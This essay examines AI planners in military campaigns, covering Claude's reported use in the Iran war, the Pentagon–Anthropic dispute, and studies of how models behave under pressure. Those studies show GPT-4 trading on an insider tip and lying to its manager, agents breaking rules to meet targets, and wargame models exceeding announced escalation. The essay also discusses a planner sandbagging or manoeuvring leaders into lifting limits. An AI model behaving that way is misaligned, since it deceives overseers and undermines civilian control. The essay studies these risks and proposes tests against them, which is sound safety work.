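The extent of Claude's role in the Iran war is uncertain. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They probably conflated the number of targets American forces struck that day, about 1,000, with the number Maven and Claude suggested. The *Washington Post* report they cite, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered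 warfare*, said that Maven and Claude had suggested "hundreds of targets", with coordinates and an order of importance.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other programs work together but does not itself recommend targets. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his staff used advanced AI tools but did not name any. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. There is therefore good evidence that Maven helped choose and rank targets in Iran, but much weaker evidence of what Claude contributed.

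### Target lists and campaign plans

Defense One describes how a command normally plans an air strike. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that aircraft must not hit. Specialists match the targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planning staff then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for aircrews.

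Ranking targets means deciding which known objects to hit first, while planning a campaign also involves deciding what the bombing should achieve, predicting how the enemy is likely to respond and choosing when to stop. President Johnson's buffer zones around Hanoi and Haiphong removed targets from the list, while his bombing pauses and ban on ground troops in Laos constrained the whole campaign. An AI system that proposes or ranks courses of action for a campaign is a planner and would need to handle both kinds of limit.

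There is much less public evidence that militaries use AI to plan operations than that they use it to rank targets. CSIS reports that Palantir's documentation lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a prototype for planning operations across a whole region. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon was due to demonstrate this and its other priority AI projects for the first time by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had missed the deadline and had not said how the projects were going.

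A limit on bombing can fail even when everyone accepts it. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The ban on bombing schools is legal rather than political, and nobody has shown that AI picked the target. But an AI planner told to avoid certain sites for political reasons would make the same mistake if its data were out of date.

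The pace of the campaign also rules out Johnson's method of control, which was to choose targets a week or two at a time. At 1,000 targets a day, one person working round the clock would have about 86 seconds for each. Leaders who want limits at that pace have to set rules in advance and depend on staff and software to apply them. Approving each strike is a weak safeguard by comparison. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control.

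### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, published its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The strategy directs the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to use new models within 30 days of their public release.

The strategy requires models free from suppliers' usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications", under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Within 180 days, every new contract for AI services was to permit "any lawful use".

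It also loosens the Pentagon's own requirements. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who think the Pentagon is now deploying models faster than it can evaluate them, agree that it should have removed many of these barriers long ago.

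The board's powers cover matters such as data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring, so it cannot suspend rules of engagement. It affects political limits indirectly, because it can waive testing requirements, and the Pentagon would have to test a model to learn whether it keeps to a president's limits.

Political restraints go beyond the law, so a contract that permits "any lawful use" of a model does not ensure that the model will follow them, though the contract does not stop a president from imposing them.

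### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while both limits were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

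Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that he held these views because he knew how the models fail, and that he was not trying to second-guess military operations. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

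Hegseth met him on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses, or he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump wrote that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military "fights and wins wars", and he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. When the Iran war began the next day, Claude was still running inside Maven because Trump had allowed six months to phase it out.

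Trump's post repeats the old complaint about tied hands, but in 1967 officers were objecting to limits set by an elected president, whereas in 2026 the president and his defence secretary objected to limits set by a private company. Unlike Johnson's restraints, Anthropic's terms were not chosen by a political leader, so a person who supports firm civilian control of the military could reasonably side with the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether a vital tool will work.

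The Pentagon's position has the same weakness as the critique of the Vietnam War, because it needs evidence that the limits did significant harm. American forces used Claude in a major war while the disputed terms were still unresolved, and neither court's account describes a battle or mission that those terms harmed. The Pentagon has a stronger argument about future operations, since a commander cannot risk discovering in the middle of one that a model will refuse an order.

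The two courts that heard the dispute described that risk differently. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. The court knew that Claude had refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, but that agency had been using the commercial version. The federal appeals court in Washington gave more weight to refusals. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The court also noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation abroad, although Amodei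 had said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Both accounts could be true. A company with no access to a deployed model cannot switch it off, but training can still make the model refuse certain requests. The Pentagon therefore had a legitimate reason to test Claude for refusals and to choose another supplier if Claude failed, but treating the company as a possible saboteur requires far more evidence.

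The courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim and found that the government had punished the company for its criticism. Axios expected an appeal in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld a separate designation 2–1, writing that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely.

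### The June 2026 memorandum

While the lawsuits continued, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Pentagon had already reduced its dependence on Anthropic on 1 May, when it increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

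The memorandum also requires much of what a president would want from a planner. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and must follow the law and government policies and guidance. That wording covers political limits if somebody writes them down as policy or guidance. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and reliability as performing "as required". A planner that ignored an order to stay away from a border would fail the definition of reliability, provided the order was among its requirements and somebody tested for it.

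There may be no one with the time or staff to run such tests. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for making AI systems dependable nor funds the work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete by April. The shortage may ease, because the memorandum ordered intelligence and defence officials to draft standard testing methods within 120 days.

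### Language models in wargames

Researchers outside government have begun to examine how language models behave when they control a country in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play eight imaginary nations over fourteen turns. All five models, which are now long out of date, escalated at least some of the time, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

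For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action had been replaced was told.

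The models picked from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the numerical scores that Payne used to measure escalation. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, threats or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
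| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack, or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games it played with a deadline, but in only one of the six it played without one. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. He sensibly concludes that a model that looks cautious in one setting also needs testing under time pressure, because real commanders regularly face deadlines such as approaching bad weather or shrinking stocks of munitions.

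Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all actions. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its own level of force only a quarter of the time.

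The models often went further than they had announced. Claude matched its stated intention 84 per cent of the time at low levels of force, but at middle levels, around the first use of nuclear weapons, it exceeded its announcement 70 per cent of the time. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time overall. However, these announcements were messages to an enemy, and misleading an enemy is a normal part of war, so a model that bluffs an opponent might still obey its own government.

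More encouragingly, Claude never chose all-out war, even though it lost four of its six deadline games against other models. No instruction imposed that limit, and Payne thinks the model learned it in training. But all-out war might not have won those games either, so it is unknown whether the limit caused any of the losses.

Near the end of a game about a regime's survival, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". But a simulated accident turned the campaign into all-out war. In the main text, Payne attributes both of the all-out wars that GPT-5.2 started to accidents, though some of his footnotes list them as the model's own choices.

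### What the games leave out

Payne's percentages are a poor forecast of what a model would do in a real command. His models played heads of state with nobody above them, whereas a model used for planning would draft options for officers who are themselves under orders. He also told the models to play particular characters, such as the leader of a declining power, in crises where backing down might encourage other rivals, and this setup invites dramatic responses. A model may also treat a written crisis as fiction, in which nobody really dies and a nuclear war can make the plot more interesting.

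Only models played Payne's game, so its results don't show how people would play it. An earlier study, published by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the researchers described the crisis strongly affected the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extended this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

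Comparisons within a simulation are more useful than the raw rates. If a model behaves very differently when given a deadline, that is a reason to check for the same change in a fielded system, even if the game exaggerates the effect. The games also reveal behavior that would be too dangerous to discover in a real crisis.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

Tests outside the military come closer to the situation of a planner who is under orders. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had the language model GPT-4 act as a trader for an imaginary firm. They told it that management did not approve of insider trading, put it under pressure to make money, and then gave it an insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs, and when it did, it usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. It broke the rule less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

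Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They gave AI agents office tasks with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking a rule. A few models seldom broke the rules, but most did so in a substantial share of runs, and more capable models were not consistently more compliant. This variation suggests that the problem depends on how developers train a model and is not inherent in the technology.

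An AI planner would face the same kind of pressure if its users judged it by the damage its plans did to the enemy, because every target it spared in a forbidden zone would lower its score. But the rules in these tests mostly forbade plainly wrong acts, such as fraud, which developers train models to avoid anyway. A political restraint is different because the forbidden target is lawful and may be killing one's own troops. Training a model to prevent harm might even make it more likely to recommend the strike.

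Neither the wargames nor the office tests measured this directly. Payne and Rivera did not give their models a superior who forbade a useful action, and Li's agents were not fighting a war. A direct test would give a model the same campaign with and without a political limit that made winning harder, then check whether its plans kept to the limit and whether it honestly reported the limit's military effects.

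## Designing a planner that keeps to political limits

### The price of a limit

The dispute over Vietnam has a simple mathematical form. A military staff looks for the plan with the greatest military effect among those that political leaders permit:

maximise effect(plan), where the plan stays within the limit

If the leaders remove the limit, the best plan can only improve or stay the same, because every plan they permitted before is still available. The improvement is the price of the limit:

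price = best effect without the limit − best effect within it

The critique holds that Johnson's limits had a very high price. McNamara answered, in the case of Haiphong, that the price was low. Another answer is that the sum leaves out the cost of a wider war, which a president has to count:

score = effect − (chance of a wider war × cost of a wider war)

In an invented example, the best plan within a political limit has an effect of 60 and a 1 per cent chance of causing a wider war. The best plan without the limit has an effect of 80 and a 10 per cent chance. The limit therefore reduces the effect by 20 and the chance of a wider war by 9 percentage points. If a wider war would do harm of 500 on the same scale, the plan within the limit scores 60 − 0.01 × 500 = 55, and the other scores 80 − 0.10 × 500 = 30. The limit is worth keeping if a wider war would do harm of more than about 222 (20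 ÷ 0.09), the point at which the two plans score the same.

The result depends heavily on how much risk the government adds by lifting the limit.

| Added chance of a wider war | Cost of a wider war above which the limit pays |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 667 |
| 9 points | 222 |
| 20 points | 100 |

Two people can agree on how terrible a war with China would have been and still disagree about one of Johnson's limits, because they may differ on how much lifting it would have raised the risk of that war. Chinese records suggest that invading North Vietnam would have raised the risk a lot and heavier bombing much less, so it makes little sense to judge all of Johnson's limits together.

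The critique's fourth claim, that South Vietnam would have survived, also affects the calculation. If the South had only a 30 per cent chance of surviving under either plan, and the effect had no value unless it survived, the gain from lifting the limit would fall from 20 to 6. The limit would then be worth keeping if the harm from a wider war exceeded about 67. A planner that counts only damage to the enemy would leave out the South's chance of survival.

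### Penalties and hard constraints

Engineers can make an AI planner respect a limit in two main ways. They can impose a hard constraint, which rules out any plan that crosses the limit no matter how much it would gain, or a penalty, which lowers such a plan's score but still lets the planner choose it.

If engineers score the plans in the example by effect alone and set a penalty of 15 for crossing, the plan that crosses scores 80 − 15 = 65 and the plan that doesn't scores 60, so the planner chooses to cross. A hard constraint would prevent this, as would any penalty above 20.

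A penalty that always equaled the true expected harm of crossing would be ideal, because the planner would then cross only when crossing was worth it. Here that penalty is 0.09 × 500 = 45. But somebody has to estimate the harm, and the penalty of 15 is what an engineer would set after judging the added risk to be 3 points instead of 9. A planner that searches thousands of plans and estimates the risk of each will also tend to pick those whose risk it has underestimated, because they look best. The gain from crossing also varies, so a penalty of 25 might prevent crossing in a quiet week but not when a besieged base raises the gain to 40.

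Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that engineers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, partly because sometimes no penalty produces the intended result. Suppose that leaders will accept up to ten air strikes a week in a buffer zone, and that the campaign's effect is 60 with no strikes there, 62 with ten and 80 with forty. With a penalty of 0.4 points per strike, the planner orders forty, which score 64. With a penalty of 0.6, it orders none. No penalty per strike makes ten the best choice, because strikes beyond the tenth add more on average than the first ten. American airmen made the same assumption when they argued that a concentrated blow would achieve more than the same bombs spread over years. If they were right, a planner with a fixed penalty per strike would order either all-out bombing or none, depending on the size of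 the penalty.

Ramirez and colleagues found a similar jump when they trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Of the 20 penalties they tried, the 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or lower, and the other six pushed it to 75 per cent or higher. They then used a method that raises the penalty while the model is violating the requirement and lowers it when the model more than meets it. This method reached the target with 15 of its 20 settings and classified 84 per cent of cases correctly, against 74 per cent for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

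Their argument about accountability matters more for a government. If a president forbids strikes within 30 miles of a border and somebody changes the figure to 20, anyone who reads the order can see the change. An engineer who lowers a penalty from 45 to 15 may relax the limit just as much, but the change looks like routine tuning.

Penalizing only the strikes beyond the tenth would solve the problem in the example, as long as the penalty for each was more than 0.6 points. This works because the limit is built into the penalty, but the right size can still be hard to set. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, every penalty above some threshold makes the best policy safe to within a chosen tolerance, but the engineer still has to find the threshold. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as one that grows with the square of the excess, generally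 match a limit exactly only if they are infinitely large, and that large penalties can make a system too cautious.

Hard constraints have their own drawbacks. A planner under one will not break it however large the gain, even if rescuing a trapped company means stepping a yard over a line. Training a system to obey is also difficult. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, engineers often cap the average number of violations, which still allows some. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims instead for no violations, with high reliability. It reports that when violations are frequent or hard to remove, existing methods with adjustable penalties tend to concentrate on avoiding them and do the task poorly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that these penalty methods do not guarantee strict compliance until training has settled. Even a system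 that kept to a limit throughout training may cross it in a situation it has never met.

### Where to put the limit

Writing a rule into a language model's instructions does not create a hard constraint in this sense. The model may weigh the rule against its goal, as if the rule carried a penalty of unknown size. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave AI agents travel-planning tasks with rules to follow. The agents satisfied fewer of the rules when the tasks ran beyond fifty steps or the software tools occasionally failed. Compliance fell more for users' explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

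Jiang and Tang also set tasks that agents could not complete without breaking a rule, such as one that banned flying but set a deadline only a flight could meet. The right response was to refuse and explain why. Agents tended to break the rule instead, and better reasoning made this worse because they used it to justify the violation. A planner told to defeat an enemy within limits that make victory impossible would face much the same problem.

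Any limit that engineers can state exactly is therefore safer in a separate program. The program can compare each proposed strike with a map and reject those inside a buffer zone, whatever reasons the planner gives. It does not need information about how badly the war is going. Jiang and Tang similarly suggest shielding the part of a system that makes decisions from signs of urgency, though their work on this is preliminary.

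The program cannot check every political limit. In 1965, for example, officials did not want the bombing and troop deployments to look like preparations for an invasion, and a list of coordinates cannot capture that. A planner may also miss a limit that nobody has written down. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes analysing written orders to extract the higher commander's intent, but its example of a constraint is geographic, a river that runs from east to west. Somebody would have to turn a president's worries about Beijing into written instructions before such a system could use them.

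A planner could also obey every written limit and still undermine those limits. It might place troops where only an advance across a forbidden border could save them, forcing the president to permit one. This danger is an inference from how optimisation works, and no experiment has shown a military planner doing this. If a plan's score improves when leaders later lift a limit, a thorough search will favour plans that push them to lift it. Engineers can remove that incentive by scoring every plan as though the limit will last for the whole war.

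Different instructions call for different treatment, and Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for preferences.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Do not deliberately attack a working hospital | Hard constraint that no leader or commander can lift |
| Political restraint | Do not strike within 30 miles of China | Hard constraint that only political leaders, or someone they name, can lift |
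| Preference | Spare bridges that civilians will need after the war, where possible | Penalty |

### Bias from doctrine, memoirs and ratings

A planner may keep to a limit and still give slanted advice about it. Officers who blamed political limits for the defeat in Vietnam wrote much of the material that a military model would learn from. Developers already use such material. Park, In and colleagues (2026, *SALUTE*), some of whom work for the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, collected 8,119 public documents from the American armed services and the Department of War. They used most of this text, along with ten years of official military news, to adapt a general language model to defence work.

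Training documents can shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a fairly small model and asked each to choose between a proper and an improper action for an AI. The ordinary version chose the improper action 45 per cent of the time. Making about 1 per cent of the training text invented documents about AI systems behaving well reduced that rate to 9 per cent, while documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51 per cent.

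The good documents still made a large difference after the developers' usual further training, but the bad ones did not leave the model worse than the ordinary version. The experiment is therefore better evidence that documents can improve a model than that they can do it lasting harm. It also used stories about AI, and nobody has run the same experiment with generals' memoirs, so the claim that a planner would pick up a distaste for limits from Sharp and Westmoreland is an inference by analogy.

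The inference must also account for current doctrine. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a condensed version of the American manual on joint planning, describes operational planning as taking place "within resource and policy limitations". A model trained on that manual would learn to treat political limits as an ordinary part of the job, but one trained mainly on memoirs and speeches that object to such limits might not. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on different mixtures of these texts and comparing their plans.

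Adding books by the critique's opponents to the training data might not remove an existing bias. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented cheating on tests as acceptable, hoping to keep it from misbehaving more widely once it learned to cheat. The model spoke of cheating more favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can introduce new associations but struggle to replace old ones. A planner might similarly give a balanced account of Johnson's limits when asked and still draft plans that push against comparable limits, so evaluators should judge its plans rather than its opinions.

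Human ratings are another possible source of bias. Developers often show people two answers and ask which is better, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choice. In the standard version, answers with scores a and b satisfy:

chance that a rater prefers the first answer = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If officers prefer the plan that presses harder against a limit in 70 per cent of comparisons, that plan's score will be about 0.85 higher than the other's, and the planner will learn to write more plans like it. Officers might also reward a planner for exaggerating what a limit costs, even if every plan it writes obeys the limit.

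*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 social groups. The models consistently agreed with some groups more than others, the order of agreement was similar across models, and instructions in the prompt did not correct this. The study did not involve soldiers or trace the pattern to particular raters, so applying it to officers is also an inference. But many of the rising officers in the Triangle survey wanted to insist on their own rules of engagement, which is reason enough to check who does the rating. Developers could ask for separate marks for a plan's military quality and its respect for limits, and include civilian officials among the raters. They should use simulations to check claims about how much a limit weakens a plan, because a rater's approval does not show that an estimate is right.

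A planner could also be biased towards caution. A commercial model trained to avoid harm might exaggerate the danger of every strike, and a president who relied on it would be as badly informed as one who relied on Sharp.

### Real options and candour

American doctrine is now meant to prevent narrow sets of options like the one President Obama complained about in 2009. Under a rewritten JP 5-0, contingency plans should contain several strategic options, including ways to escalate and de-escalate (NDU Press, 2017).

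An AI planner could produce a narrow menu without any intent to manipulate. Its five highest-scoring plans may be five versions of the same plan, and changing the weights in the score may not help. In the buffer-zone example, no penalty per strike selected the plan with ten strikes, although it was the best plan for a president who would accept at most ten. A better method is to find the best plan at each of several fixed levels of force or risk. This produces middle options even if a weighted score would not favour them. Applying this method to the advice presidents receive is an inference from the mathematics, but it would have given Obama the middle option that he had to demand.

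A planner that obeys in silence would also fail its leaders. McMaster blamed the Joint Chiefs of 1965 for letting Johnson go ahead without their candid advice, and a planner could do the same by producing the best permitted plan without mentioning that it will probably fail. It is doubtful that current models would give such a warning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. For each of ten crises, the models read ten to twelve invented documents and wrote a brief. Another model marked the briefs against lists of requirements written by experts, which contained 1,257 requirements in total.

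The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. The models did best, at 72 per cent, on the constraints and restraints a force must observe. They met only 33 per cent of the requirements that called for a judgment the documents did not state, and 38 per cent of those on decisions the commander would have to make later. Most failures were omissions. In one crisis, American forces had to protect Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change that the president had not approved. One requirement was to point out that these two tasks were in tension and had to be kept apart. A planner that copies a limit accurately into its brief may well miss this kind of conflict.

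The benchmark has no briefs written by human staffs, so it cannot show that officers would do better. It also measures whether a model's brief includes a limit, not whether the model's later plans keep to it. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which has a Pentagon contract for planning software, though the models' low scores do little to promote such software.

A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, with no message that the model had refused. This lack of candour matters because a commander can work around an open refusal but may not notice that a brief is incomplete.

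### What the planner should report

A useful planner would keep to the limit, report how much the limit reduces the expected effect, offer several workable options within it, and say when the permitted means cannot achieve the aim. It need not judge how bad a wider war would be, which is for political leaders to decide. In the worked example, the planner could report that the limit reduces the expected effect from 80 to 60, that lifting it would raise the risk of a wider war from 1 to 10 per cent, and that the limit is worth keeping if the harm from such a war would exceed 222 on the same scale. It should give ranges, because the risk figures are guesses, and list the assumptions that would change the answer if they were wrong.

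The mining of Haiphong shows what such a report might have contained in 1967. Even with the harbour mined and supply facilities bombed freely, analysts expected the North to be able to import far more than the communist forces in the South needed from outside. The limit therefore made little difference to the supply of the war in the South. No one knew how much pressure on Hanoi's leaders it gave up, or how much risk hitting Soviet ships would add. Sharp and McNamara would not have agreed after reading this, but they would have known that they disagreed more about Hanoi's will and Moscow's reaction than about the quantity of supplies.

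Once the method that adjusts penalties automatically settles on a final penalty, that penalty measures how much the result would improve if leaders loosened the limit slightly, for example by shrinking a buffer zone by a mile. Removing the whole zone could bring a very different improvement, since the important targets may all lie near its centre. To measure that improvement, the planner also has to work out the best plan without the limit. Leaders may not want a finished plan for a forbidden campaign in circulation, because supporters of the campaign could leak it. They could have a separate copy of the planner estimate the unrestricted result and pass on only the figures.

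The adjustable penalty can also show that an aim is out of reach. Ramirez and colleagues note that if the penalty never stops growing, the system often cannot satisfy the constraint. A planner that finds no adequate plan should report this and identify the smallest changes that would help, such as a later deadline, more troops, a looser limit or a more modest aim. A government needs this information to apply Weinberger's test on winning.

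Such a warning could become a way to resist a limit, just as a high troop estimate can. In Feaver's model, an agent shirks more readily when nobody can detect it. Civilians can check software for shirking more easily than they can check a general. They can run the planner on the same question a hundred times and get independent answers, which no general could give. They can also change one assumption at a time and give the same problem to another company's planner.

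### A paired test

The same advantage lets evaluators test directly how a planner handles limits. They would run the planner many times on the same campaign, with and without a political limit, and score the plans with an independent simulation. The limit should forbid something lawful and useful.

| What to compare | Good result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the version with the limit | None crosses it or works to force leaders to lift it | The planner crosses it, or moves troops so that leaders have little choice |
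| Effort within the limit | The plan is about as good as the best that other planners find | The plan is much worse than it needs to be |
| Reported price | Close to the difference that the simulation finds | Much higher or lower |
| Estimated risk of the forbidden action | The same in both versions | Lower when the limit stands in the way |
| Warnings that the aim is out of reach | They appear when no permitted plan can succeed, and only then | They are missing, or they appear whenever there is a limit |

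The planner's own plans are not enough to show how much a political limit lowers the achievable score. Suppose that it scores 80 without the limit and 50 within it. If another planner finds a permitted plan that scores 60, the limit accounts for only 20 points of the drop, and the first planner's poor work accounts for the other 10. That planner might be holding back, like an officer who carries out an unwelcome order as slowly as possible, or it might lack skill. Evaluators could tell the two apart by adding a limit of similar difficulty that nobody would resent, such as a flooded road. If the planner copes well with the flood but badly with the president's order, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

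The comparison of risk estimates needs no simulation. The chance that China would respond to a landing is the same whether or not the president has forbidden one. A planner that gives 10 per cent when the landing is permitted and 3 per cent when it is arguing against a ban has let its goal affect its forecast. (An order can carry information about what leaders know, so the evaluators should give the planner the same intelligence in both versions.)

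Li and colleagues ran a similar test, writing each of their 40 office scenarios in two versions that differed only in how strongly the instructions demanded a result. One model, Grok-4.20, broke the rules in 56 per cent of runs when a target was merely attractive and 69 per cent when the instructions said it must be met. The planner test would instead keep the pressure constant and vary the limit. Li and colleagues also found that models often judged their own conduct to be wrong when shown it afterwards, so watching a planner at work is a better test than asking it whether it respects limits.

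The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, so its true failure rate across scenarios could still be almost 9 per cent. Evaluators would need about 370 varied scenarios with no failures to lower that upper bound to 1 per cent. Even then, the result would apply only to campaigns like those tested, and a planner that can tell a test from a real war may behave differently in a real war.

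### Objections to obedience

Political leaders may forbid everything that could achieve their aim, or issue orders that contradict each other. A planner that must obey all of them will have nothing to propose. If it chose which order to drop, it would be making a decision that the limits were meant to reserve for politicians. It should instead identify the conflicting orders and ask leaders to resolve the conflict. A force under attack may not have time to wait for an answer, so leaders need to say in advance which orders take priority.

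Limits also lead to deaths. A planner that followed Johnson's rule about waiting for missile sites to act first would have sent some pilots to their deaths. No design removes this objection. Leaders can reduce the harm by writing exceptions for self-defence, as McChrystal's directive did in Afghanistan, and by giving commanders a fast way to ask for permission. The planner can help by estimating how many American and civilian deaths would result from keeping a limit, so that a president who keeps it knows the consequences. Keeping the limit can still be right if a wider war would kill far more people.

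A limit that the planner cannot break need not be permanent. Johnson changed his target list many times, and a rule trained into a model would be slow to change and difficult to inspect. Leaders should instead keep political limits in a separate file that the planner cannot edit and that records who changed each limit and when. This design protects political control of the war, but it would not stop a president from lifting a wise limit.

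The hardest objection is that an AI planner that never breaks a limit may be easier to exploit than a human staff that sometimes does. An enemy can learn the limits by watching where no bombs fall. North Vietnam put its guns around the targets that Washington permitted and used the protected areas as sanctuaries. Keeping the limits secret would help for a while, but some limits are meant partly to reassure other countries, and secret limits can't do that. Johnson, for example, wanted Beijing to see that he was not about to invade the North.

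Leaders can instead ask the planner to recalculate the loss from a limit as the enemy adapts. If the enemy moves so much into a sanctuary that the loss in the worked example rises from 20 to 35, the limit is worth keeping only if a wider war would cause a loss of more than about 389. The president should still keep the limit if a wider war would cause a loss of 500, but should now lift it if that loss would be 300, which would have justified the limit before the enemy moved.
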